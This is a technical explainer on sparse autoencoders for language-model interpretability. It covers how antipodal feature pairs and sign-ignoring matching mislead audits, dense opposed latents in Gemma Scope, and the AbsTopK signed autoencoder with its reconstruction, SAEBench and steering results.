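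The two inert matches in the good autoencoder occurred because absolute cosine ignores sign, so it paired each feature with a latent whose decoder direction pointed the opposite way. In the rerun, feature 8 matched latent 78 with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but the cosine itself was negative. Latent 78 was also the best match for feature 1, with the correct sign. It was active on every input that contained feature 1 alone, and its ablation specificity was 535. Features 5 and 0 shared latent 22 in the same way, with feature 5 matching at an absolute cosine of 0.9998 but with the wrong sign.

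The sharing comes from the toy network's weights, which store features 1 and 8 as an antipodal pair (cosine −0.9998) and features 0 and 5 as another (cosine −0.9999). When feature 8 is present alone, the activation points away from latent 78's decoder direction, so the latent's pre-activation is negative and the ReLU sets the latent to zero. All three inert matches in the degraded autoencoder's rerun were also the negative members of antipodal pairs, at absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995. The fourth inert match, which appeared only on the other software build, was not the negative member of an antipodal pair. Its latent had a cosine of 0.924 and narrowly missed being among the 13 active latents.

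Steering nevertheless worked. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310, and doing the same to latent 22 raised feature 5 with a specificity of 203. For the three pairs in the degraded autoencoder, specificity ranged from 143 to 261. These latents can therefore be used to write the feature but not to read it, so the audit treats the two kinds of failure separately.

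Setting latent 78 to −1 adds −d₇₈ to the reconstruction, and −d₇₈ points almost exactly along feature 8. Any vector with that direction would have the same effect, wherever it came from. The encoder can never give the latent a negative value. The steering result therefore confirms that the decoder direction lies on the right axis, which the cosine had already established. It doesn't show whether the autoencoder represents feature 8 at all.

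The steering sign has to be right, though. An early version of the steering code always pushed latents in the positive direction. In a test case with an opposed match, this pushed the feature's output below zero, and the toy network's ReLU removed the change, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

### Whether another latent carries the feature

According to the audit, the autoencoder learned one latent for each shared axis, and better training could not remove the resulting failure. But latent 78 is inactive on inputs that contain feature 8, so it doesn't help reconstruct them. Either other latents reconstruct these inputs, or the autoencoder loses feature 8.

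The autoencoder could have a split pair for this axis, with latent 78 pointing along feature 1 and a second latent pointing along feature 8. The two features' directions are within about one degree of exact opposites, so both latents would have an absolute cosine near 1 with both features. The matching procedure picks whichever latent is slightly closer to the axis, so it would usually pick the same one for both features. That latent would activate for one feature but never for the other. The audit would then report one inert feature per pair, as it did, even though the autoencoder had a working latent for each feature.

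The audit keeps only the latent with the largest absolute cosine, so it does not search separately for the best latent of matching sign. It also does not report how well the autoencoder reconstructs inputs that contain only feature 8. The ablation code calculates the output for feature 8 before removing the latent, and that output would show whether anything else was carrying the feature. The average reconstruction error would not show this, because a rare feature adds little to the average even if the autoencoder misses it every time.

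Both the autoencoder's setup and theory give reasons to expect a second latent. The autoencoder had 128 latents for 22 well-represented features, and TopK does not penalize having a latent for each direction in the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the best nonnegative code for data on a single axis under an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the best code has one latent if more than half of the inputs are at one extreme of the axis, and two latents with opposite decoder directions otherwise. The inputs from two rare antipodal features are mostly at zero, in the middle of the axis, so the theory predicts two latents.

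But that result describes an ideal L1 code for one isolated axis, and the audit used TopK autoencoders trained on many axes at once. At most 16 features can avoid every positive overlap in 8 dimensions, and the network had 22, so the axes were not all separate. Several latents at an angle to feature 8 might reconstruct it together, or the latent that should have covered it might have died in training. A search by signed cosine would distinguish a split pair from these other possibilities.

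The audit shows that latent 78 cannot detect feature 8, because the latent is zero every time the feature appears. Feature 8 counts as "recovered" by this latent only because the matching rule ignores the sign of the cosine. With signed cosines, feature 8 would either match a different latent or count as not recovered. Either way, it would no longer be a recovered feature whose latent points in the opposite direction, so the claim that better training cannot remove such cases holds only if the matching ignores sign.

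Ignoring sign makes sense for a signed code, where flipping the signs of both a latent and its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but the unsigned measure has remained in use for nonnegative codes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also matches latents to known features by absolute cosine, but assigns each latent to at most one feature. This rule would prevent two opposite features from both being matched to latent 78. It could still match each feature to the latent for its opposite, because swapping the two latents of a split pair hardly changes their absolute cosines.

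Their benchmark has a second safeguard, which measures how well each latent's activity predicts the presence of its closest feature. A latent that was always off when its supposed feature was present would score badly. However, the benchmark is unlikely to produce the problem, because it places 16,384 features in nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and the largest absolute cosine between a feature and any other averages about 0.15.

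### A small census in GPT-2

The audit also applied the same tests to a published autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The autoencoder has 24,576 latents, according to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. The true feature directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so the audit estimated them. For each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping, glassblowing and cartography, it used eight prompts about the concept and eight that were not. The estimated direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token.

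Even with the threshold lowered to an absolute cosine of 0.5, only 7 of the 83 concepts had a matching latent. One of those 7 latents (14%) was inactive on all eight of its concept's prompts, but with so few latents, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 58%. Eight inactive prompts are also weak evidence that a latent never activates on its concept. A latent active on 30% of texts about beekeeping would be inactive on all eight independently chosen ones about 6% of the time.

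The interventions were also inconclusive. Among the 7 recovered concepts, the median ablation specificity was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34. This interval includes 1, the value at which removing the latent affects words related to its own concept no more than those related to other concepts. The census's one inert match shows that a latent can pass a loose cosine test without responding to the concept, but not how often this happens or whether antipodal storage is the cause.

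Its other finding was that a few latents were the closest match for many unrelated concepts. Latent 14149 was closest for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines of both signs and absolute values from 0.30 to 0.70. This resembles the shared latents in the toy network, but error in the estimated directions could also produce it. The difference between two averages of eight prompts contains considerable chance variation, mostly along the directions with the most variation between prompts, and the sign of that variation is random. In an earlier batch, building prompts from a common template made such sharing more frequent, which also suggests that it comes from how the directions were estimated.

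### One feature or two

In the toy network, features 1 and 8 are two features because the experimenter defined them that way. The activations alone would not have revealed this. Elhage and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity when they trained a network to compute absolute values. Each input was a single number between −1 and 1, but they suggested that it could be analysed as two features, a "positive feature" and a "negative feature".

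One signed feature can be exactly equivalent to two one-sided features stored in opposite directions. For example, a signed feature might be zero on 90% of inputs and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 on the rest, while two one-sided features that never occur together might each be present on 5% of inputs, with strengths uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the one-sided features are stored in opposite directions, the hidden unit has the same distribution of values in both cases. An autoencoder would therefore receive the same data and could not learn a different code for each case. Allowing signed latents would not remove this ambiguity. Even on known antipodal pairs, the signed autoencoders in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* largely failed to give each pair one latent once two or more pairs were active together.

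If the two features were independent instead of mutually exclusive, the distributions would differ only slightly. Both features would be present on 0.25% of inputs, or about one in 39 of the inputs with either feature. On those inputs, the hidden unit would hold the difference between their strengths, which is also between −1 and 1 and looks like any other value. Features stored in opposite directions and features with opposite meanings both rarely occur together, so neither a 180-degree angle nor a lack of overlap in the data is good evidence for a signed feature. This applies both to toy networks and to the opposed latents of a language model's autoencoder.

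An experimenter who can choose the inputs can do somewhat better by constructing one that contains what each end represents. If a network stored references to Martin Luther King and descriptions of music as opposites, a sentence about a song in his honour would give a value near zero, and the network would lose both features. A review that praises the food and attacks the service might also give a value near zero on a sentiment axis, but zero could be the correct value for a mixed review.

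## Opposed latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so any search for an axis that an autoencoder has split must start from the latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) started from the latents of the published Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. These autoencoders have 16,384 latents per layer, use a JumpReLU, and reconstruct the residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads and adds to.

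The study is about dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some are active on nearly half. Researchers had often treated dense latents as a fault of training, because an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty is supposed to find features that are usually absent, and because the texts that activate a dense latent seldom suggest a label for it.

### The antipodality score

Each latent has a decoder direction d and an encoder direction e, the row of W_enc that produces its pre-activation. Sun and colleagues score latent i by comparing it with every other latent j:

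sᵢ = the largest value, over all j ≠ i, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Take two invented latents in a plane:

latent A: e = (0.6, 0.8), d = (1, 0)

latent B: e = (−0.8, −0.6), d = (−0.98, 0.2)

The encoder cosine is −0.48 − 0.48 = −0.96 and the decoder cosine is −0.98, so the product is 0.94. If a third latent has cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with latent A, their product is 0.2, so A's score stays at 0.94.

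Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, because the product of two positive cosines is positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found scores near 1 only where both cosines were near −1. A high score is also unlikely to occur by chance. According to *Feature Geometry*, the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. If all the directions were random, even the best of a latent's 16,383 possible partners would give a score below 0.01.

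Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9. Scores also rose with density in a second Gemma Scope layer and in TopK autoencoders that Sun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the two members of a pair are never active on the same token.

These observations fit the earlier calculation, in which a signed variable that is seldom zero gets two latents. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, two latents are always enough for an ideal L1 code on a single axis, even if the variable has a cluster of extreme values. The best zero point for such a code is also close to the median, so neither latent should be active on more than half of the inputs, which matches the upper limit observed in practice.

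### Whether training invents the pairs

To find out whether dense latents come from the model or from the autoencoder's training, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of its dense latents, set the part of every activation in that subspace to zero, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents, though it should have had some if training produced them whatever the data. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of latents that weren't dense, the new autoencoder had many more dense latents. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settles within the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't get rid of them.

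The experiment is good evidence that something in the model's activations varies on most tokens and that dense latents reconstruct it, but it doesn't show that the model has two features per pair of latents. Deleting a subspace removes both directions along every line in it, so the dense latents would disappear whether each line held one signed feature, two antipodal features or a count with its mean subtracted. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the pairs disappear when latents are allowed to be negative. The latents are therefore dense because of the model's activations, but they come in pairs because they have to be nonnegative.

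The choice of axes within the subspace may also come from the autoencoder. Suppose two signed variables u and v are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, along perpendicular directions. Split pairs along these directions reconstruct both exactly, with an average total activation of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Split pairs along the two diagonals also reconstruct both exactly. Their total activation is

(|u + v| + |u − v|) / √2 = √2 × the larger of |u| and |v|

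which averages 0.94. Two latents are active either way, so an L0 penalty or TopK is indifferent, and an L1 penalty slightly prefers the diagonals, on which every latent mixes u with v. Sparse features don't have this problem to the same degree, because usually only one of them is present and a latent along its own direction is cheapest.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own variables. The workshop paper supports this concern, since autoencoders trained from different random starting values learned the same dense subspace but different individual latents. Rejoining a pair therefore recovers a line that the autoencoder learned, which the model may or may not use.

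Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, suspect that activations contain a dense component with few dimensions, which is unsuited to a sparse code and causes many of the dense latents. To test this, they run a small linear bottleneck alongside the autoencoder to absorb that component, so the sparse code doesn't have to represent it. The bottleneck can output negative numbers, so it doesn't need pairs of opposed latents.

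*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) reported that dense latents align with the directions in which activations vary most. The later, fuller study found only partial alignment. One pair reconstructed most of the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, but the other dense latents had little of their length in even the top five components. This finding is also hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's view that the opposed pairs in Gemma Scope lie along a single dominant axis.

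### Position in a sentence, a paragraph or a text

Some dense latents track a token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Sun and colleagues found them with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the rank orders of two quantities agree. They used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and counted a latent as tracking position if its correlation with any of the three distances had an absolute value above 0.4.

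For the correlation, they used the raw projection of each activation onto the latent's decoder direction instead of the latent's value. This projection can be negative. They reasoned that the direction itself probably carries the position, whether or not the projection exceeds the JumpReLU threshold.

For example, if the projection falls steadily from 3 at the start of a sentence to −3 at the end, and two opposed latents each have a threshold of 1, one latent is active in the first third of the sentence and the other in the last third. Both are zero in the middle third, so they don't distinguish the tokens there, whereas the raw projection puts all the tokens in order. That order doesn't depend on where the autoencoder places zero, because adding a constant to every value leaves their order unchanged. However, the projection also picks up any other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular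 to this one.

This kind of pair is clearly better interpreted as a single axis, because the two latents cover different ranges of the same count. Two opposed latents also have correlations of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so a tally of position latents can include the same axis twice.

The distances only approximate what the model tracks. One latent in layer 5 follows the distance from the start of a paragraph, but it did not respond to line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted only for formatting. Latents that follow sentences also tend to correlate with the distance from the last line break, because full stops and line breaks occur together. A pair may therefore cover a mixture of the two distances, as in the calculation with diagonals.

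### A pair that follows the model's uncertainty

The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in that activation have little direct effect on the scores, even when the model puts a large value there. By Sun and colleagues' measure, about 0.4% of latents in the layer 25 autoencoder had more than a fifth of their encoder's length in the ten directions with the least effect. Three quarters of these latents were dense, accounting for 40% of the layer's dense latents.

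Latents 13748 and 14325 are one such opposed pair. Their combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the model activation's value along the pair's axis with the decoder bias's value along that axis. This lowered the entropy, but by much less when they froze the scaling factor of RMSNorm, the step that divides the activation by its overall size before the unembedding matrix is applied.

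That points to a mechanism. Suppose the part of the activation that determines the scores has length 3, and the value along the weak axis is 4. The total length is 5, and after division by 5 the useful part has length 0.6. If the value along the weak axis is 0, the total length is 3 and the useful part has length 1. A larger value on the weak axis therefore shrinks all the scores towards each other and makes the prediction less certain. (RMSNorm also multiplies by a constant, which makes no difference here.)

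Values of −4 and 4 on the axis give the activation the same total length, so if the axis acts only through length, entropy depends on the distance from zero and not on the sign. Subtracting one latent from the other gives a position on the axis, while adding them gives the distance from the autoencoder's zero. RMSNorm depends on the distance from the activation's own zero, which may be in a different place because of the decoder bias. If the bias puts every token on the same side of the activation's zero, the difference between the latents will rise or fall steadily with length. If tokens lie on both sides, a researcher should add the bias back to the difference and take the absolute value. Rejoining the pair is still right in this case, but a label such as "uncertain versus confident" for its two ends could be wrong.

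Sun and colleagues found that removing other latents along the weak directions had a negligible effect on entropy, so the same explanation doesn't cover every latent along those directions.

### Pairs whose ends change meaning between texts

In the middle layers, some pairs switch from one latent to the other when the subject of a text changes, and each latent stays active over a long run of tokens. The subjects they respond to differ from text to text. In layer 12, latent 7541 responded to facts about a casino in one text, while latent 2009 responded to the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the two responded to healthcare and the other to a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these latents context-binding and suggest that such a pair works like a register that records which of the current subjects is active.

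They tested this by steering, in these steps:

1. Gemma reads a text of at least 400 tokens, and the researchers collect the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent of the pair was active.
2. Gemma continues the text without any intervention. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the continuation is more like the phrases of one latent, more like those of the other, or unclear.
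3. The researchers remove the pair's subspace from the activation, add one latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the text, and let Gemma continue again. They do the same for the other latent.
4. Gemini judges the steered continuations. Wherever the verdict has changed, the researchers record whether it changed in the direction of the steering.

For the layer 12 pair of latents 14906 and 14599, 76.5% of the changes were in the right direction, and for one pair in layer 13, 81.5% were. If steering had no effect, no more than about half should be in the right direction. The pairs in the results that Sun and colleagues plot have at least 40 changes each. If the changes were independent, a pair with 40 would reach 75% by chance about once in a thousand times.

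The judge then received phrases from other texts on which the same latents had been active. For the eleven pairs with the best steering results, 2.4% to 5.1% of verdicts were unclear with phrases from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% with phrases from other texts. For the casino pair, the share rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

Part of that rise would occur whatever the latents meant, because a judge can more easily match a continuation of an article about a casino with other passages from that article than with a passage about healthcare. Latents with a fixed meaning would be a useful baseline. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, should yield recognisable continuations even when the examples come from other texts. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because both sets of phrases in that comparison come from the same text and a shared subject favours neither.

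Steering doesn't settle whether the ends change meaning, though. The pair could represent a constant but very abstract contrast that looks different in every text, and Sun and colleagues say they can't rule this out. When they had a language model explain latent 7541 from examples within one text, it gave specific explanations, such as a particular band or series of books. From examples across texts, it gave explanations like lists of related items, or a specific action that has happened. These fit almost anything, so they neither identify an abstract contrast nor rule one out.

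Either way, a global label for each latent would be misleading. An automatic labeller given the casino article and a few like it might call latent 7541 a gambling feature and latent 2009 a business feature, but neither name would help interpret the latents on the next text.

### Latents for opposite words

Opposed latents, then, are often not opposites in meaning. An informal study of feature geometry in Gemma Scope also tested the converse, whether latents with opposite meanings point in opposite directions. It used 20 pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, in layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, found by searching the automatically written descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents. Where several latents matched a word, it compared every combination. It calculated cosines between encoder directions and between decoder directions, both for these pairs and for 20 random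 pairs.

The average cosine for opposed pairs was close to the average for random pairs. To check that the measurement could detect a relationship, the study also compared each latent's encoder and decoder directions. Those cosines averaged between 0.72 and 0.76.

The study then searched all the latents for the most opposed decoder directions. Their descriptions had little to do with each other:

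| Layer | Cosine | One latent's description | The other's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in titles and phrases | Questions about measurements and conversions |
| 10 | −0.962 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies |
| 10 | −0.920 | Cooking and recipes | Baseball games and players |
| 20 | −0.992 | The beginning of a text | Technical and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.975 | Proper nouns | Structured data, such as lists |

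The table is not enough to conclude that these axes are meaningless. Because density and opposition are linked, many of these latents are probably dense, and dense latents have the least reliable descriptions. A labeller who saw a context-binding pair in only a few texts might describe its latents as "sports injuries" and "celestial bodies". Checking each latent's density and its activations within a single text would show whether the descriptions arose this way.

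The near-zero cosines between opposites have a weakness of their own. Happy and sad texts have something in common, since both are about emotion. Suppose the decoder directions are

happy = c + v

sad = c − v

where c is what the two share and v, at right angles to it, is the contrast. The cosine between them is then

(|c|² − |v|²) / (|c|² + |v|²)

which is 0 when c and v are equally long, although the two latents are exact opposites along v. A shared part is likely. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that groups of Gemma Scope latents that are active in the same contexts also tend to lie near each other, and opposites such as happy and sad often turn up in the same contexts. A better test would compare the *difference* between the two latents' directions with the difference between happy and sad texts.

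The study's steering results loosely fit this account. The model answered "How are you?" 20 times under each intervention, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Adding the sad latent's direction gave 8 sad answers. Subtracting the happy latent's direction gave only 2, with 15 answers unaffected. Doing both gave 12. In the notation above, subtracting happy removes emotion as well as happiness, whereas sad minus happy leaves −2v, which is only the contrast between the two. But the combined intervention was also larger, and with 20 answers per intervention, the difference between 8 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

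These twenty hand-picked pairs from two layers are evidence against the idea that everyday opposites usually lie at the two ends of a line through zero. If happy and sad were one axis that the autoencoder had cut at zero, the kind of split *AbsTopK* objects to, the two latents' directions would be nearly opposite. For most of the pairs they were not, so a single signed latent could not simply replace the two. The sample can't rule out a slight tendency for opposites to point apart, or a few axes on which they strongly do.

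### When to subtract one latent from the other

Subtracting the activations of a split pair combines them into one signed value, z₁ − z₂, along the first latent's decoder direction. This loses little if the two decoder directions are nearly opposite. At a cosine of −0.98, it discards a perpendicular part about a fifth as long as the second latent's contribution, or 4% of the squared length. The two latents should also never be active together, because the same difference could come from one latent active alone.

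Those conditions are geometric, and two features that point in opposite directions and never occur together would meet both. Subtracting one latent from the other gives a useful reading only if both measure the same quantity on either side of zero. One can check each side separately. For a pair of position latents, larger values of one should mean earlier tokens among those where it is active, and larger values of the other should mean later tokens among those where it is active. If both hold, the difference orders all the tokens by position except those in the gap between the thresholds, which the raw projection orders better. If the difference correlates with position only because of which latent is active, it gives no more information than labelling each token by its active latent.

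A pair in layer 2 seems better suited to two labels. Latent 15089 is active on words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, and latent 13092 on proper nouns and on words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues tested how well a word's class predicts whether such latents are active, not how active they are. So there is no evidence yet of a scale from one group to the other, and proper nouns are hardly the opposite of other nouns.

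Context-binding pairs need a mixture of the two approaches. The difference between the two latents' activations is a good way to follow a switch of subject within one text, but each text needs its own names for the two ends.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. For an unexplained pair, it is safer to record the signed value without naming either end.

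Happy and sad latents that are at right angles to each other should stay separate, even though "happy" and "sad" are opposites, because a story about a bittersweet reunion may activate both.

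## AbsTopK, a sparse autoencoder that keeps negative values

An autoencoder with signed latents doesn't need to split an axis into a pair of latents that researchers would then have to find and rejoin. In October 2025, Xudong Zhu, Mohammad Mahdi Khalili and Zhihui Zhu proposed one in *AbsTopK*, which they presented at ICLR 2026. Their autoencoder differs from TopK only in that it keeps the k pre-activations with the largest magnitudes, whatever their signs, and passes them to the decoder unchanged.

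### The encoder as one step of sparse coding

The rule comes from a derivation that also covers ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. It starts from dictionary learning, which looks for a matrix of directions D, a bias b and, for each activation x, a sparse code z that together make this quantity small:

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

R is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse, and λ sets its strength. When D and b are fixed, only z remains to be found, and this is the problem of sparse coding. The squared error is smooth, so an algorithm can follow its gradient downhill, but the usual penalties have a kink or a jump at zero. The proximal gradient method gets around this by splitting each step into two moves. It first follows the gradient of the squared error alone and arrives at some code u. It then replaces u with the code that best balances closeness to u against a low penalty:

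prox(u) = the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z)

This second move is the proximal operator of the penalty.

The gradient of the squared error is Dᵀ(Dz + b − x). If the method starts at z = 0 and takes a step of size 1, the first move leads to u = Dᵀ(x − b), which is a reading of the centred activation along every direction. One complete step therefore gives

z = prox(Dᵀx − Dᵀb)

*AbsTopK* then replaces Dᵀ with a learned matrix W_enc and −Dᵀb with a learned vector b_enc. This gives z = prox(W_enc x + b_enc), which is the usual encoder of a sparse autoencoder with the proximal operator as the activation function σ, so choosing σ means choosing a penalty.

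For ReLU, the penalty is L1 with the added condition that z can't be negative. This shrinks values as in the one-variable example, so the operator is a ReLU with its bias lowered by λ. For JumpReLU, the penalty is λ for each nonzero latent, which again produces a threshold, at √(2λ). These constants differ from the earlier λ/2 and √λ only because the squared error is now multiplied by ½. TopK comes from a penalty that allows at most k nonzero latents.

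| Penalty | Latents must be nonnegative | Latents may be negative |
|---|---|---|
| λ times the sum of magnitudes | ReLU(u − λ) | Every u moves towards zero by λ and stops there |
| λ for each nonzero latent | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) | Keeps u if its magnitude exceeds √(2λ) |
| At most k nonzero latents | TopK with a ReLU | AbsTopK |

All three penalties are the same for 3 and −3. Nonnegativity is a separate condition, and removing it gives the versions in the last column. Zhu and his co-authors trained only the version in the bottom row and left a two-sided JumpReLU for later work.

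The derivation shows that a code can be sparse without being nonnegative, but not that requiring nonnegativity is a mistake. If the features really are one-sided, the constraint z ≥ 0 describes them correctly and rules out wrong explanations. For example, when three directions lie 120 degrees apart, an autoencoder without the constraint could use a single negative strength on one direction in place of positive strengths on the other two.

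### Four numbers through both rules

Suppose k = 2 and the pre-activations are (3, −4, 1, −0.5). Suppose also that the four decoder directions, d₁ to d₄, are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the activation is exactly 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₃ − 0.5d₄, so its squared length is 26.25.

| Rule | Code | Squared error | Share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 16.25 | 62% |
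| AbsTopK | (3, −4, 0, 0) | 1.25 | 5% |

Raising k doesn't help TopK, because its ReLU removes the −4 however many latents it may keep.

Now give TopK four more latents, with encoder and decoder directions exactly opposite to the first four. The pre-activations become

(3, −4, 1, −0.5, −3, 4, −1, 0.5)

and the two largest are 3 and 4. The reconstruction is 3d₁ + 4(−d₂), the same as AbsTopK's. This works for any input, because the magnitude of u is simply the larger of u and −u. An AbsTopK autoencoder with n latents is therefore a TopK autoencoder with 2n latents in which every latent has an exact opposite. A comparison of the two designs with equal numbers of latents gives AbsTopK twice as many directions.

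AbsTopK doesn't always gain from this, because a TopK autoencoder with n latents is not a special case of an AbsTopK autoencoder with n latents. Suppose a latent should be active on texts about beekeeping but not on other texts about farming. A TopK encoder can give the latent a strongly negative pre-activation on the other farming texts, and the ReLU will set it to zero. In AbsTopK, that pre-activation would be among the k largest magnitudes, so the decoder would subtract the beekeeping direction from the reconstruction of a text about wheat. An AbsTopK encoder therefore has the stricter requirement of keeping each latent near zero whenever its feature is absent.

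### Reconstruction and benchmark scores

The October 2025 version of *AbsTopK* compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The ICLR version added Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the original four models, each autoencoder had 16 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions (for example, 76 for GPT-2 small and 256 for Qwen3-4B).

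On layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. Qwen3-4B also predicted text better when AbsTopK's reconstructions replaced its activations than when the other two autoencoders' reconstructions did. The ranking was similar for most of the other models and layers.

Six further tests came from SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The October 2025 version covered eight combinations of model and layer, which makes 48 comparisons. AbsTopK had the highest score in 40 of them and tied for it in one. It led every time on two tests that remove latents:

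- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The test removes selected latents and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back. AbsTopK scored between 0.18 and 0.35, on average about 0.06 above TopK.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class of text and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. AbsTopK's average lead over TopK was again about 0.06.

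Both tests may favour a signed code because removing one signed latent removes both ends of an axis, which takes two removals in a nonnegative code. This advantage would be unrelated to the quality of the latents. A test that removes equal numbers of latents from each autoencoder can remove up to twice as many directions from AbsTopK.

### Steering compared with difference-in-means

Difference-in-means, which the GPT-2 census also used, is a simple way to find a steering direction. It takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The method needs labelled examples for every concept, but earlier studies found that it steered better than sparse autoencoders. *AbsTopK* reports that signed latents match or surpass it.

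The test steered models towards safer behaviour and measured the effect on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In this test, a higher HarmBench score means safer answers. The test also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure how much steering damaged the models' general ability.

| Test and method | Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 |
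|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, unsteered | 77.3 | 77.3 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU, JumpReLU | 75.0 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| MMLU, TopK | 75.2 | 75.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| MMLU, AbsTopK | 75.9 | 76.4 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, difference-in-means | 75.8 | 76.4 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| HarmBench, unsteered | 17.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| HarmBench, JumpReLU | 79.1 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| HarmBench, TopK | 78.2 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
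| HarmBench, AbsTopK | 81.3 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| HarmBench, difference-in-means | 80.6 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

AbsTopK never scores below difference-in-means on MMLU, but its lead is at most 0.3 points. On HarmBench it is ahead once and behind three times. The ICLR version adds a fourth case where it is behind, on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 91.3 against 92.4. Without a measure of how much these scores vary between training runs, the results support saying that AbsTopK "matches" difference-in-means, but not that it "surpasses" it. AbsTopK's clearest gain is over the other autoencoders on Gemma's MMLU scores, which steering with TopK lowered by 3.1 and 3.7 points and steering with AbsTopK lowered by 0.9 and 1.2.

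The table shows that AbsTopK learned a somewhat better direction to add. Adding a given direction has the same effect whether or not the autoencoder could have given that latent a negative value, so this gain doesn't depend on signed codes themselves. Extra room in the dictionary could also explain why the direction is better.

### The latent for "man" and "woman"

Latent 15741, from the slides for *AbsTopK*, is the example that comes closest to showing a signed feature. It is positive on "man" in three sentences and negative on "woman" in the same sentences. In one of them the man "remained calm and focused on her work", so someone seems to have written the sentences about a woman and swapped the noun. The pairs are good controls because each differs in only one word, so that word must be what changes the sign.

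The example shows that training can produce a latent with "man" on one side and "woman" on the other. Because the presenters chose the example, it doesn't show how common such latents are. It also doesn't show that the latent represents gender. A gender latent should also separate "king" from "queen" and "he" from "she", and a random sample of its negative values shouldn't come mostly from words unrelated to women.

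There is also less to save on such an axis than the example suggests. *AbsTopK* treats "man" as people plus male and "woman" as people plus female, so that one signed gender latent can replace a male latent and a female one. But two latents for the whole words "man" and "woman" would also do, and only one of them would be active at a time. A gender axis pays off when many words share it. For 20 pairs of words like king and queen, the options are:

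| Code | Latents | Active on each word |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per word | 40 | 1 |
| One latent for what each pair shares, plus male and female latents | 22 | 2 |
| One latent for what each pair shares, plus a signed gender latent | 21 | 2 |

Almost all of the saving comes from sharing the axis between words. Allowing negative values saves one more latent.

The ICLR version of *AbsTopK* includes a broader count, which is more informative than the chosen example. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the positive and negative sides of latents in Gemma 2 2B had clear meanings, and whether those meanings were opposites.

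| Autoencoder and layer | Both sides meaningful and opposite | Both sides meaningful but not opposite | Only one side meaningful | No clear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsTopK, layer 12 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 56.4% | 13.9% |
| TopK, layer 12 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 78.8% | 15.9% |
| AbsTopK, layer 16 | 21.5% | 9.7% | 57.8% | 11.0% |
| TopK, layer 16 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 80.3% | 15.6% |

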